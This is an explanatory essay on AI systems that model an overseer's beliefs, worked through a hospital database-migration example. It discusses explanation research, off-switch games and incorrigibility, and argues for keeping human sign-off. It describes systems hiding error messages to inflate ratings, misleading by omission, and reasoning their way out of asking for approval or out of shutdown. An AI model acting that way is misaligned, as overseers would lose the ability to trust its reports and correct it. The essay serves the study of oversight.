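If the administrator can't tell what she has misunderstood, the AI system that wrote the plan might be able to. It could estimate what she expects to happen during the migration, compare this with its own predictions, and report the differences. To do this, it needs a model of the overseer, meaning a representation of what she believes, what she expects and what she would approve. The system could use this model to correct her mistakes, but it could also use it to find wording that makes her stop asking questions.

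### An AI that only displays plans

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought the group had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool AI would work out which action scores best on some measure and then summarise the calculation, including what would probably happen along the way. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users, because it would have no goal that a trick could serve.

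Yudkowsky, who worked for the group, replied that the summary was much harder than it sounded. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Developers might therefore require the tool's plans to be understandable. But a program needs a precise version of that requirement, and Yudkowsky's sketch of one went roughly like this:

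1. Model the user and the world.
2. For each possible explanation, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after hearing it.
3. Choose an explanation on that basis.

A system that follows these steps chooses its words for their predicted effect on a person, so its answers depend heavily on how the developers score that effect. If they score only whether the user ends up with accurate expectations, the system may give a harmful answer that makes itself true. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that nothing will help and death is near. The patient believes this and takes their own life, which fulfills the prediction and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the developers instead score only how good the result is, the system may tell the user something false that leads them to the result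 it rates highest.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* concluded that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. If a summary counts as good when people later agree that it was, it will score well if the plan itself changes people's minds until they agree. Developers can't solve this by asking people to pick the best of several summaries, because those people wouldn't know what had been summarised. Armstrong allowed that developers could train a system on small problems and spot-check its summaries, but thought this too weak for plans that affect everyone's future. Spot-checking is a better safeguard for the hospital, which can convert a copy of its records and compare the results with the summary.

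Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Karnofsky's example. Google Maps displays every route in the same format, without having to predict how a particular driver will react. A planning system could do the same, but then it couldn't detect that the administrator had misread the display.

### Do what I mean

AI alignment researchers use the phrase "do what I mean" for systems that rely on a model of what their user wants or believes. They distinguish several levels, which would work as follows for the migration.

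| Level | What the system has | What it does about the migration |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | The literal request | Plans to move the records, and leaves people to look for every side effect |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | General knowledge of what people care about | Avoids plans that obviously endanger patients |
| Do What You Know I Understood | A model of what the administrator believes | Tells her that she seems to expect backups to continue, and that they will stop |
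| Do What I Know I Mean | A model that predicts her preferences | Works out why she wants a new database and plans for that purpose |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | An estimate of how new facts would change her mind | Notices that she would reject the plan if she knew about the notes field |
| Extrapolated volition | An estimate of what she, or everyone, would want with more knowledge and better reasoning | Acts on that estimate |

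The third level suits an overseer best, because the system reports a difference and leaves the decision to her. (The last two levels raise the question of whether the system should act on what she would want if she were better informed.) But the third level also depends on the second. The administrator has many false beliefs about the databases, most of them harmless, so listing them all would be useless. The system has to model what she cares about, which includes lost allergy records but not the names of the tables.

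### Finding the smallest correction

The closest working method comes from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. People judge a plan by their own picture of the situation, which may differ from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that compares the planner's model with the one the person believes the planner is using. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, requirements and effects of every action.

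An explanation is a set of corrections, E, to the person's model, M. The method looks for the smallest set that makes the plan, π, appear to be the best one available:

C(π, M + E) = C\*(M + E)

The left side is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model. Every correction has to agree with the planner's own model.

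Suppose the migration plan now begins with the staff copying the whole old database onto a separate machine, which adds 3 hours to the 40 for the rest. Both models require the hospital to have a recent copy of its records at all times, but they differ in three ways.

| | Administrator's model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backups | Continue during the migration | Stop when the migration begins |
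| Allergies without a match | Become codes | Go into a notes field and trigger no warning |
| Goal of the plan | Every record arrives and every drug warning works | Every record arrives |

The administrator thinks the extra copy is a waste of time, because in her model a 40-hour plan without it would work just as well. The system tries the corrections one at a time. If it corrects only her belief about the goal, the 40-hour plan still looks better to her. If it corrects only her belief about the allergies, the plan no longer achieves what she thinks is its goal. But if it tells her that the backups stop, she can see that the 40-hour plan would leave the hospital without a recent copy. The 43-hour plan is then the shortest one that works in her model, so the search ends.

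She has learned something true and relevant but still believes that every drug warning will work. Nothing in the method favored correcting that belief, because the belief makes the plan look good.

Chakraborti and colleagues recognise that a minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may fall over. If someone who doesn't know this wonders why Fetch tucks in its arm, it is enough to explain that moving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered body, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. The researchers therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that will still work whatever else the person learns about the planner's model.

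For the migration, this second kind of explanation would contain two facts: the backups stop, and the plan doesn't aim to keep every drug warning working. The administrator would surely call the engineer on learning about the drug warnings. But this kind takes longer to compute. In four small block-stacking problems, finding one took between 5 and 18 minutes, compared with about two minutes at most for a minimal explanation. Even minimal explanations became slow to find as the models diverged, and with ten differences the hardest problem took nearly two hours.

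A method that looks for the smallest explanation can also give none, even when the overseer has misunderstood the plan. Suppose the system's goal doesn't require a recent copy, so its plan leaves out the extra step. The administrator assumes that the nightly backups will continue. The plan is already the best one in her model, so the method has nothing to correct. If a disk then fails on Saturday, the hospital may lose records that she thought were safe. To warn her, a system would have to look for differences between her model and its own that change what she expects to happen, including those that make the plan look better than it is.

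### Do these explanations help people?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments based on an imaginary rescue, in which a robot inside a damaged building has a newer map than its commander outside. In the first, 22 people played the robot and explained their route by correcting a teammate's map. Most marked every difference, but when the researchers also asked for as little information as possible, most marked only the smallest set of differences needed to explain the route. So people do sometimes explain plans the way the method does. But the participants were less sure that such corrections were enough, and many added their own notes.

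In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the route shown was the best one or merely workable, and they could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly, and the majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

The growth in trust would be worrying if people couldn't catch the robot's mistakes, and the experiment couldn't test whether they could. The researchers threatened a large penalty for accepting an impossible route, but they never showed people an impossible route. After a complete explanation, the correct answer was that the route was the best, so anyone who simply believed the robot would also have been right. Incomplete explanations provide better evidence of understanding. They sometimes showed only that a route was workable, and people usually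 gave the right answer then too.

The robot also knew what was on the commander's map, because the researchers had drawn the map and given it to the robot. No planning system at the hospital would have that advantage. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists among the method's usual assumptions that the planner has access to the person's model and that the planner's own model is correct. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the method also treats people as perfectly rational. Given the same facts, the administrator would have to find the optimal plan as reliably as the computer does.

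*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete model of the person. When the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm asks why it can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of objects and possible actions, and infers which belief the user and the robot don't share. In simulated tests, the language model was right every time about objects that the robot hadn't detected, and 79% of the time about actions whose requirements the robot believed were unmet. Some of the errors occurred because the language model mistook "ikea_bagganas", the product name under which the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet, for a bag. A glossary of unusual names raised the 79% to 92%.

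Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. Their method also starts from a question, and the administrator has no reason to ask about backups that she assumes are running.

### Can an outsider judge comprehension better?

To point out a misunderstanding unprompted, the AI has to detect one that the overseer has missed. People judging their own comprehension of texts do only slightly better than chance, which is a low standard to beat, but an observer still might not do better.

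Teachers are experienced observers. Engelen and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 studies in which the correlation between teachers' judgements and pupils' results was 0.63, so teachers know fairly well which pupils do better than others. The researchers then tested something closer to the administrator's case by asking 14 teachers to estimate how many questions each child in their class had answered correctly about each of several texts. The teachers had taught these classes for nine months on average, and for some of the children they could also see keywords or summaries the child had written.

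The teachers' gamma averaged −0.02, no better than guessing, compared with the children's own 0.10. Both figures are close to zero, so the children may not have been better judges. Teachers gave higher estimates when a child had written more incorrect keywords, perhaps because they didn't read the keywords carefully or relied on their general opinion of the child. An AI system could make the same mistake. It might correctly judge that the administrator learns quickly but fail to identify which step she had misunderstood.

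Teaching software makes such estimates from pupils' answers instead. In a common method called knowledge tracing, the program keeps a probability that the pupil has mastered each skill and updates it after every answer. If p is the probability before a correct answer, s the chance that someone who has the skill slips up, and g the chance that someone without it guesses correctly, the new probability is

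p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Suppose the program gives the administrator a 50% chance of understanding the conversion, with s at 10% and g at 25%. A correct answer raises this to 78%, and a wrong one lowers it to 12%. Programs can estimate s and g well when thousands of pupils do the same exercises. A hospital's planning system might be able to estimate them for routine migrations, and could find that most administrators misunderstand the conversion without having any information about this one. It would have no such record for a novel plan. In either case, the estimate of her understanding comes from testing her, and a system that only watched her read would have much less evidence.

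Language models might learn more from the questions she asks and how she phrases them. Researchers already use these models as stand-ins for people when evaluating explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines what 14 models wrote after a classifier had rejected an applicant and suggested changes that would reverse the decision. In 10 of the models, responses that called a change feasible also tended to express more willingness to make it, as the researchers had expected from 13 human quotations in an earlier study. This shows that the models can talk about an explanation somewhat as people do. But the researchers note that they compared only expressed understanding, which is different from predicting which question a particular administrator will get wrong.

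A direct test would compare how accurately the administrator and an AI system predict her answers to the same questions. Engelen and colleagues made a similar comparison with teachers. Neither *Beyond Proxy Metrics* nor the robot experiments included one with AI systems, so they don't show whether the system would predict her answers more accurately than she would.

### How the model could mislead her

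A system can be right about most of the overseer's beliefs and still miss one that matters. If 20 of her beliefs are relevant to the plan and the system has a 95% chance of being right about each, independently, it has a 64% chance of being wrong about at least one. If it wrongly assumes she knows that the backups stop, it won't tell her. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for every model the person might plausibly have. These are safer, but the less the system knows about her, the more facts they have to include.

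The system's model may be wrong too. Suppose the administrator expects the wards to go on entering records on Saturday, but the system's model predicts that they will stop. She may be right, because she wrote the rota. A system that assumed its model was correct would try to change her mind. Besch and colleagues let the user contradict the robot, for instance by telling it that a microwave is open when its model has it as closed, and the robot then changes its model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes corrections in both directions because neither side is likely to start with a complete model.

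Yudkowsky's worry about explanations chosen for their effect becomes more serious as the AI's model of the overseer improves. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), a program learned to predict which explanations would lead users to mark a robot's action as explicable. It predicted that users would accept a detour with a box after being told only that fragile boxes need inspection at a certain station, because they could infer that this box was fragile. This allows shorter explanations, but the program predicts whether users will accept an action, not whether they understand it. An explanation that reassured the administrator about the allergies without telling her what happens to them could score just as well.

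Chakraborti and colleagues forbid the planner to use facts that contradict its own model. They note that without this rule it could knowingly give false explanations, and *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) adds that these might be shorter or easier to follow than the true ones. People can't be relied on to notice false explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations by the language model GPT-3. Its deceptive explanations, which argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true, were more convincing than its honest ones. The rule doesn't prevent every kind of deception, though, since a planner can still mislead the administrator by giving some true facts and leaving out others.

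Even a system that aims for the overseer's real understanding will tend to overestimate its success. Suppose it considers 100 explanations, each of which would lead her to score 60% on a test, and its predictions of her score are typically off by 10 points in either direction. The highest prediction will be about 85%, so the system will choose the explanation it overestimates most. Similarly, a system searching for a plan she will approve picks the one whose flaw she is least likely to notice.

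Writers on "do what I mean" systems list several other risks:

- Goals that depend on a detailed model of people are complicated, so they are harder to train and more likely to break.
- An accurate psychological model of the overseer makes it easier to deceive her if something else goes wrong.
- A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a mind that could suffer.
- If the system explores what she would think after hearing unusual arguments, it may find some that are harmful to hear.
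- People whose wishes come true without effort or danger may become less careful about what they wish for.
- People stop checking a system that is almost always right.

The last of these seems the most likely at a hospital, since programmers' attention seemed to slip after a coding agent had done well. An administrator who is used to accurate warnings may take no warning as proof that she has understood the plan.

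The warnings can be worth having even if they make people complacent. Suppose the administrator alone would approve 61% of flawed plans, as assumed earlier, and that warnings would expose 95% of the flaws. With the warnings, she would approve only 5% of flawed plans even if she stopped checking for herself, and about 3% if she kept checking as well as before. The argument for keeping people alert is stronger when a single failure would be disastrous, because people may stop checking when a method works 99% of the time, even though they need it to work 99.999999% of the time.

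### Flags and written forecasts

One way to limit these risks is to use the model of the overseer only to flag possible misunderstandings. One program writes the plan without access to any model of the administrator. Another reads the finished plan and estimates what she expects to happen. For each difference, it reports the same three things: what she seems to expect, what the first program predicts, and how to check which is correct. To check the backups, she could ask the engineer to look for a backup file on the morning after a trial run.

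This keeps the planner from designing its plan around her blind spots, and the fixed form leaves the second program less room for persuasion. The second program could still choose which differences to report. The separation would also fail if the developers trained both programs on whether she approved the plan, since the second could then get her approval by not reporting differences.

The hospital can also check the model's predictions. Before the administrator sees any flags, she writes down what she expects to happen, and the model records its prediction of what she will write. Four of the answers might look like this.

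| Question | Administrator writes | System predicted she would write | System expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nightly backups run during the migration? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What happens to an allergy without a match? | It becomes a code | It goes into the notes | It goes into the notes |
| Can the wards enter records in the database over the weekend? | No, only on paper | Yes | No, only on paper |
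| How long will the old database stay readable? | Thirty days | Thirty days | Thirty days |

The system would have correctly warned her about the backups, but it would also have given her an unnecessary warning about the weekend. It would not have warned her about the allergies, because it predicted that she understood them. After fifty such questions, the hospital could work out how many of her misunderstandings the system had identified, and whether it had predicted her mistakes better than her confidence ratings did.

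The overseer's forecasts are useful even if the system is bad at identifying what she has misunderstood. Once she has written that an unmatched allergy becomes a code, nobody has to guess what she believes, and anyone who knows about the notes field can correct her. The system then needs its model of the overseer mainly to choose questions, and choosing them badly does less harm than falsely assuring her that she has understood. But if neither the system nor the engineer knows about the notes field, her wrong answer will match theirs and nobody will correct it. She should therefore compare at least some of her forecasts with the results of a trial run.

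## Should the AI correct for an overseer's misunderstanding?

Once the administrator has written that an unmatched allergy becomes a code, an AI system that knows about the notes field can tell that her approval is based on a mistake. It could tell her, or it could say nothing, work out what she would have decided without the mistake, and act on that. During training, developers could similarly count each of her past approvals as approval of what she thought the plan would do. Both the silent correction and this kind of training replace her stated decision with a model's estimate of what she meant.

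### Approval of what she thought happened

Training on human approval normally takes people's ratings at face value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding it and rewarded it. A learner that knew what they believed could have concluded that they liked grasping, and rewarded the hand only when it actually grasped the ball.

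Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. Let s be what actually happened and o what the evaluator sees of it. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o, and G(s) is how much she values s. Her rating of what she sees is then

rating(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened. When she compares two observations, she is more likely to prefer the one with the higher rating. An ordinary learner assumes that she saw everything, so it learns to produce whatever looks best to her. A learner that knows B can instead look for the values G that would explain her choices.

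In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. In a hypothetical hospital version, the system runs the conversion overnight, and the administrator sees only a log the next morning.

| What happened | What the log shows | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion worked | "Finished" | +1 |
| It failed and the system reported the error | An error message | −1 |
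| It failed and the system hid the error | Nothing | −3 |
| The system never started it | Nothing | 0 |

When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never started. She therefore rates an empty log at 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.3, which is higher than the −1 she gives an honest error message. If the conversion works half the time, a system that hides its errors gets an average rating of 0.35, but its true average value to her is −1. For a system that reports its errors, both averages are 0. Training on her ratings would teach the system to hide failures.

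Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a system wastes effort on looking good. For instance, it might fill the log with details she would rather not read so that she doesn't suspect it of doing nothing. They prove that ordinary training produces at least one of these faults if what she sees depends only on what happened and the behaviour that looks best to her isn't the best for her.

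A learner given the 10% and 90% figures, and the fact that she values an unstarted conversion at 0, can divide −0.3 by 0.1 to calculate that a hidden failure is worth −3 to her, even though she has never knowingly seen one.

### What her feedback leaves open

If the learner doesn't know how she values an unstarted conversion, it has one equation with two unknowns. Writing H for the value of a hidden failure and N for the value of not starting,

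0.1H + 0.9N = −0.3

The true values, H = −3 and N = 0, solve this equation, but so do H = 6 and N = −1. A learner that inferred the second pair would hide failures on purpose, even with an exact model of her beliefs. Rating more empty logs wouldn't help, because each one gives the same equation.

Lang and colleagues call what remains the ambiguity. It consists of every change to G that leaves all her ratings the same and that some reward function could produce in that environment. They show that with perfect knowledge of her beliefs and unlimited comparisons, a learner can determine G except for this ambiguity and an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, but the ambiguity can be dangerous. In one of their examples, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does.

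They also tried the idea on two small software-installation tasks, each with two settings. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of the four cases, while the learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was not enough to determine the answer according to the theory, so the researchers attributed the success to luck. The evaluator was a program whose beliefs they had written and given to the learner, so the experiment shows that the correction can work when the model of the overseer is perfect. They also prove that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity to begin with.

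People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of features the person thinks are present, such as a security hole or a syntax error in a program. The learner compares this list with the features actually present. In one of their examples, the evaluator overlooks the only security hole in the programs she sees, so her ratings are compatible with her liking security holes. If she also sees a program whose security hole she notices, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the first one.

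The same could happen with allergy records. Suppose the administrator gives an ordinary plan 2 points and an otherwise identical plan −8 because she notices that it loses allergy records. The learner can infer that losing them lowers a plan's score by 10 points. If she then gives 2 points to a plan because she has overlooked the same flaw, the learner can correct this to −8. She can miss some flaws, but she has to notice each kind sometimes, because otherwise her feedback contains no information about how much she would mind it.

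The learner also needs to know what the administrator noticed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model to represent what is true of a plan, and a modified copy to represent what she believes. Developers might make the copy by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. One problem is that a model can give a false answer while its internal activity still encodes the true one. A copy prompted to think like the administrator might answer that every allergy becomes a code but still represent the lost ones internally. The learner would then wrongly conclude that she knew about the lost allergies and approved.

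### When is it worth asking her?

Besides reinterpreting the overseer's verdicts after she gives them, a system that can predict her mistakes may conclude that it shouldn't ask for a verdict at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice using a robot that is meant to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

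Suppose the system estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +1 to the hospital and a 20% chance of being worth −3. Rejecting the plan is worth 0.

| What the system does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20 |
| Asks an overseer who never errs | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Asks one who approves 95% of good plans and 61% of bad ones | 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.61 × 3 ≈ 0.39 |
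| Asks one who approves 80% of both | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.16 |

A perfect overseer stops every bad plan, so asking her can never make things worse. An overseer who approves 61% of bad plans, the rate at which programmers missed silent defects, is still well worth asking. But if an overseer approves 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, her verdict has nothing to do with the plan's quality, and by its own estimate the system should act without her. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

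The result also depends on how sure the system is. If it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.96 and asking the overseer in the third row is worth about 0.92. With these payoffs, it should stop asking her once its confidence passes about 96%. Her accuracy is the same, but the few bad plans she would stop no longer make up for the good ones she would reject. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also allow for imperfect human reasoning, and conclude that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

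A good model of what the overseer would say if she understood the plan weakens this incentive further, because it gives the robot a second source of information about what she wants. In the original game, her decision is the only source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### What if the system's estimate is wrong?

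All the figures in the table come from the system, including its estimate of how good the overseer is. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when such estimates are wrong. Their robot receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person values, and does what it infers is best. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is correct.

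In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed. For example, a system might model the administrator as caring only about cost, delay and the number of records. If she rejects a plan because the drug warnings may fail, the system can't explain her refusal and attributes it to human error. Including irrelevant features in the model did much less harm, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

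They also propose a test. The robot obeys at first and checks how often its own model would have led to the same action. If the model disagrees with the orders too often, it is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. With the first ten orders as a trial period, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the test can detect a missing concern only if the concern affects those orders, so ten routine approvals would not show whether the model is missing a concern about drug warnings.

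*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple programming error can remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In Carey's example, a system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error in its reward function, the formula that scores its actions. In half of those cases, it ignores the command and causes a loss of 50 points. This 5% risk lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is enough to make using the system not worthwhile, however the person responds. If the programmers hard-code the shutdown, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command works, the loss returns.

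Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would reply that the designers should have given the system an accurate degree of uncertainty. They warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. Carey answers that people need a shutdown button for the cases in which the designers got something wrong. He thinks a test like Milli's can't solve this, because a system protected against some kinds of error remains exposed to others. He would prefer shutdown to depend on one small part of the program that people have verified. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system's incentive to ask comes from rewards it learns during training, so the approach doesn't assume built-in uncertainty but does depend on the rewards being right.

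Carey's argument seems stronger for the hospital. Asking the administrator loses about 0.04 if the system is right to be 99% sure of its plan, but gains about 0.19 if the true chance is 80%. The hospital can therefore require her signature even when the system calculates that it isn't worth having, and the engineer can enforce this by keeping the password to the live database. If she really approves good and bad plans equally often, the hospital should find a better overseer. The system's calculation may be a good reason to replace her, but it doesn't justify having no overseer.

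### What she would want if she knew more

Overruling people for their own good can sound reasonable in simple cases. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined someone who chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. This person wants box A in one sense and box B in another. The administrator likewise wants both to approve the plan and to have working drug warnings, but she can't have both.

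Proposals to act on such hidden wishes differ in how much they change about the person.

| What the system imagines changing | What it concludes about the migration | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| One fact she has wrong | She would reject the plan if she knew about the notes field | Learn the fact and decide again |
| All the relevant facts and her reasoning | She would accept a slower plan with fewer risks | Study the plan with the engineer, as far as she can follow |
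| Her values, after long reflection | She would no longer want the hospital to keep some of these records | She can't, short of becoming that person |

Yudkowsky took this idea furthest with coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a very advanced AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, wherever those extrapolated wishes agreed. Such a system wouldn't be stuck with people's present mistakes, including their moral ones. But people might reach different values depending on which arguments they heard first, and someone has to decide which kind of reflection counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky later described the proposal as too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

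Under a more cautious rule, the system uses such predictions only to decide when to warn her, much like the flags described earlier, and she decides whether to approve the plan. This has little downside when she is available and the fact is easy to explain, because if the prediction is wrong, she hears something she already knew or doesn't care about and still approves the plan.

The rule works less well in an emergency, such as when a disk starts to fail at three on Sunday morning and nobody answers the phone. The hospital could decide beforehand what the system should do then, such as stop the migration and keep the old database running. The rule also gives the overseer little protection when the system's reason is too complicated for her to follow. Replacing her judgement would be most useful in those cases, but she is also least able to tell then whether the replacement is any good.

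### Trusting a model one can't check

The correction matters only when the system predicts that the overseer would have given a different verdict if she had understood the plan. She may have misunderstood it, but the system may also have the facts wrong or be wrong about what she knows or values. If she can't follow the plan, she can't tell these possibilities apart.

Suppose she rejects the migration because she doesn't trust the list of phrasings, and the system concludes that she would approve if she knew how complete the list was. If she objects again, it can attribute that to the same misunderstanding. A system that can explain away any refusal this way can't learn from her that it is wrong, and she has no real power to reject its plans.

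The overseer can't reliably check the system's model of her herself, since she would be relying on the judgement that the system says is faulty. The system can't confirm that the model is accurate either, because an error in the model could also affect its assessment. People with poor eyesight manage a similar difficulty. Someone who can't read a distant sign can read it with prescription glasses, then walk up to it to check that they read it correctly. After enough correct readings, they have good reason to trust the glasses for signs they don't check.

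The hospital could test the model in much the same way, using plans whose results it already knows. One group of administrators would read only the proposals. A second group would also see what happened in trial runs, with an engineer's explanation. The model would receive the first group's verdicts and predict the second's. For training, Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining easily obtained judgements from people who see only part of what happened with harder-to-obtain judgements from people who see everything.

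The system should be judged by how often its corrections are right, which overall accuracy can hide. Suppose the two groups agree about 90 plans out of 100. A system that never corrected anyone would predict 90 of the informed verdicts. If it changed 12 verdicts, 7 rightly and 5 wrongly, its total would rise to 92, even though 5 of the 12 people it overruled had been right. If the hospital wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one correction in twenty was wrong, it would need to see 59 corrections in a row without an error.

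The tests should also include cases in which the person is right and the system lacks information. The engineer could withhold a fact from the system, such as the wards' decision to record weekend admissions on paper, and see whether the system defers to an administrator who knows that fact or treats her as confused.

Researchers can test parts of the method before any hospital relies on it. Lang and Forré propose starting with artificial evaluators whose beliefs are known exactly. They also suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features people can interpret, to examine the copy that is supposed to represent a person's beliefs. If the person has overlooked a security hole, the copy should lack the feature for security holes.

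None of this shows that the model will be right about plans unlike those in the tests. If the worst failures of a new kind of database would take years to appear, nobody can supply the informed verdicts, and success on ordinary migrations may be weak evidence of how the model would do there. A system that could recognise a test might also behave differently in one. So even after good results, the hospital has reason to limit what the model may do. It could let the model pause a plan she has approved so that someone else can review it, but never approve a plan she has refused. If such pauses stopped half of the bad plans she would have approved and 5% of the good ones, the value of asking her in the earlier example would rise from 0.39 to 0.54. A mistaken pause would delay the migration by a few days, whereas wrongly overriding her refusal could switch off a patient's penicillin warning.
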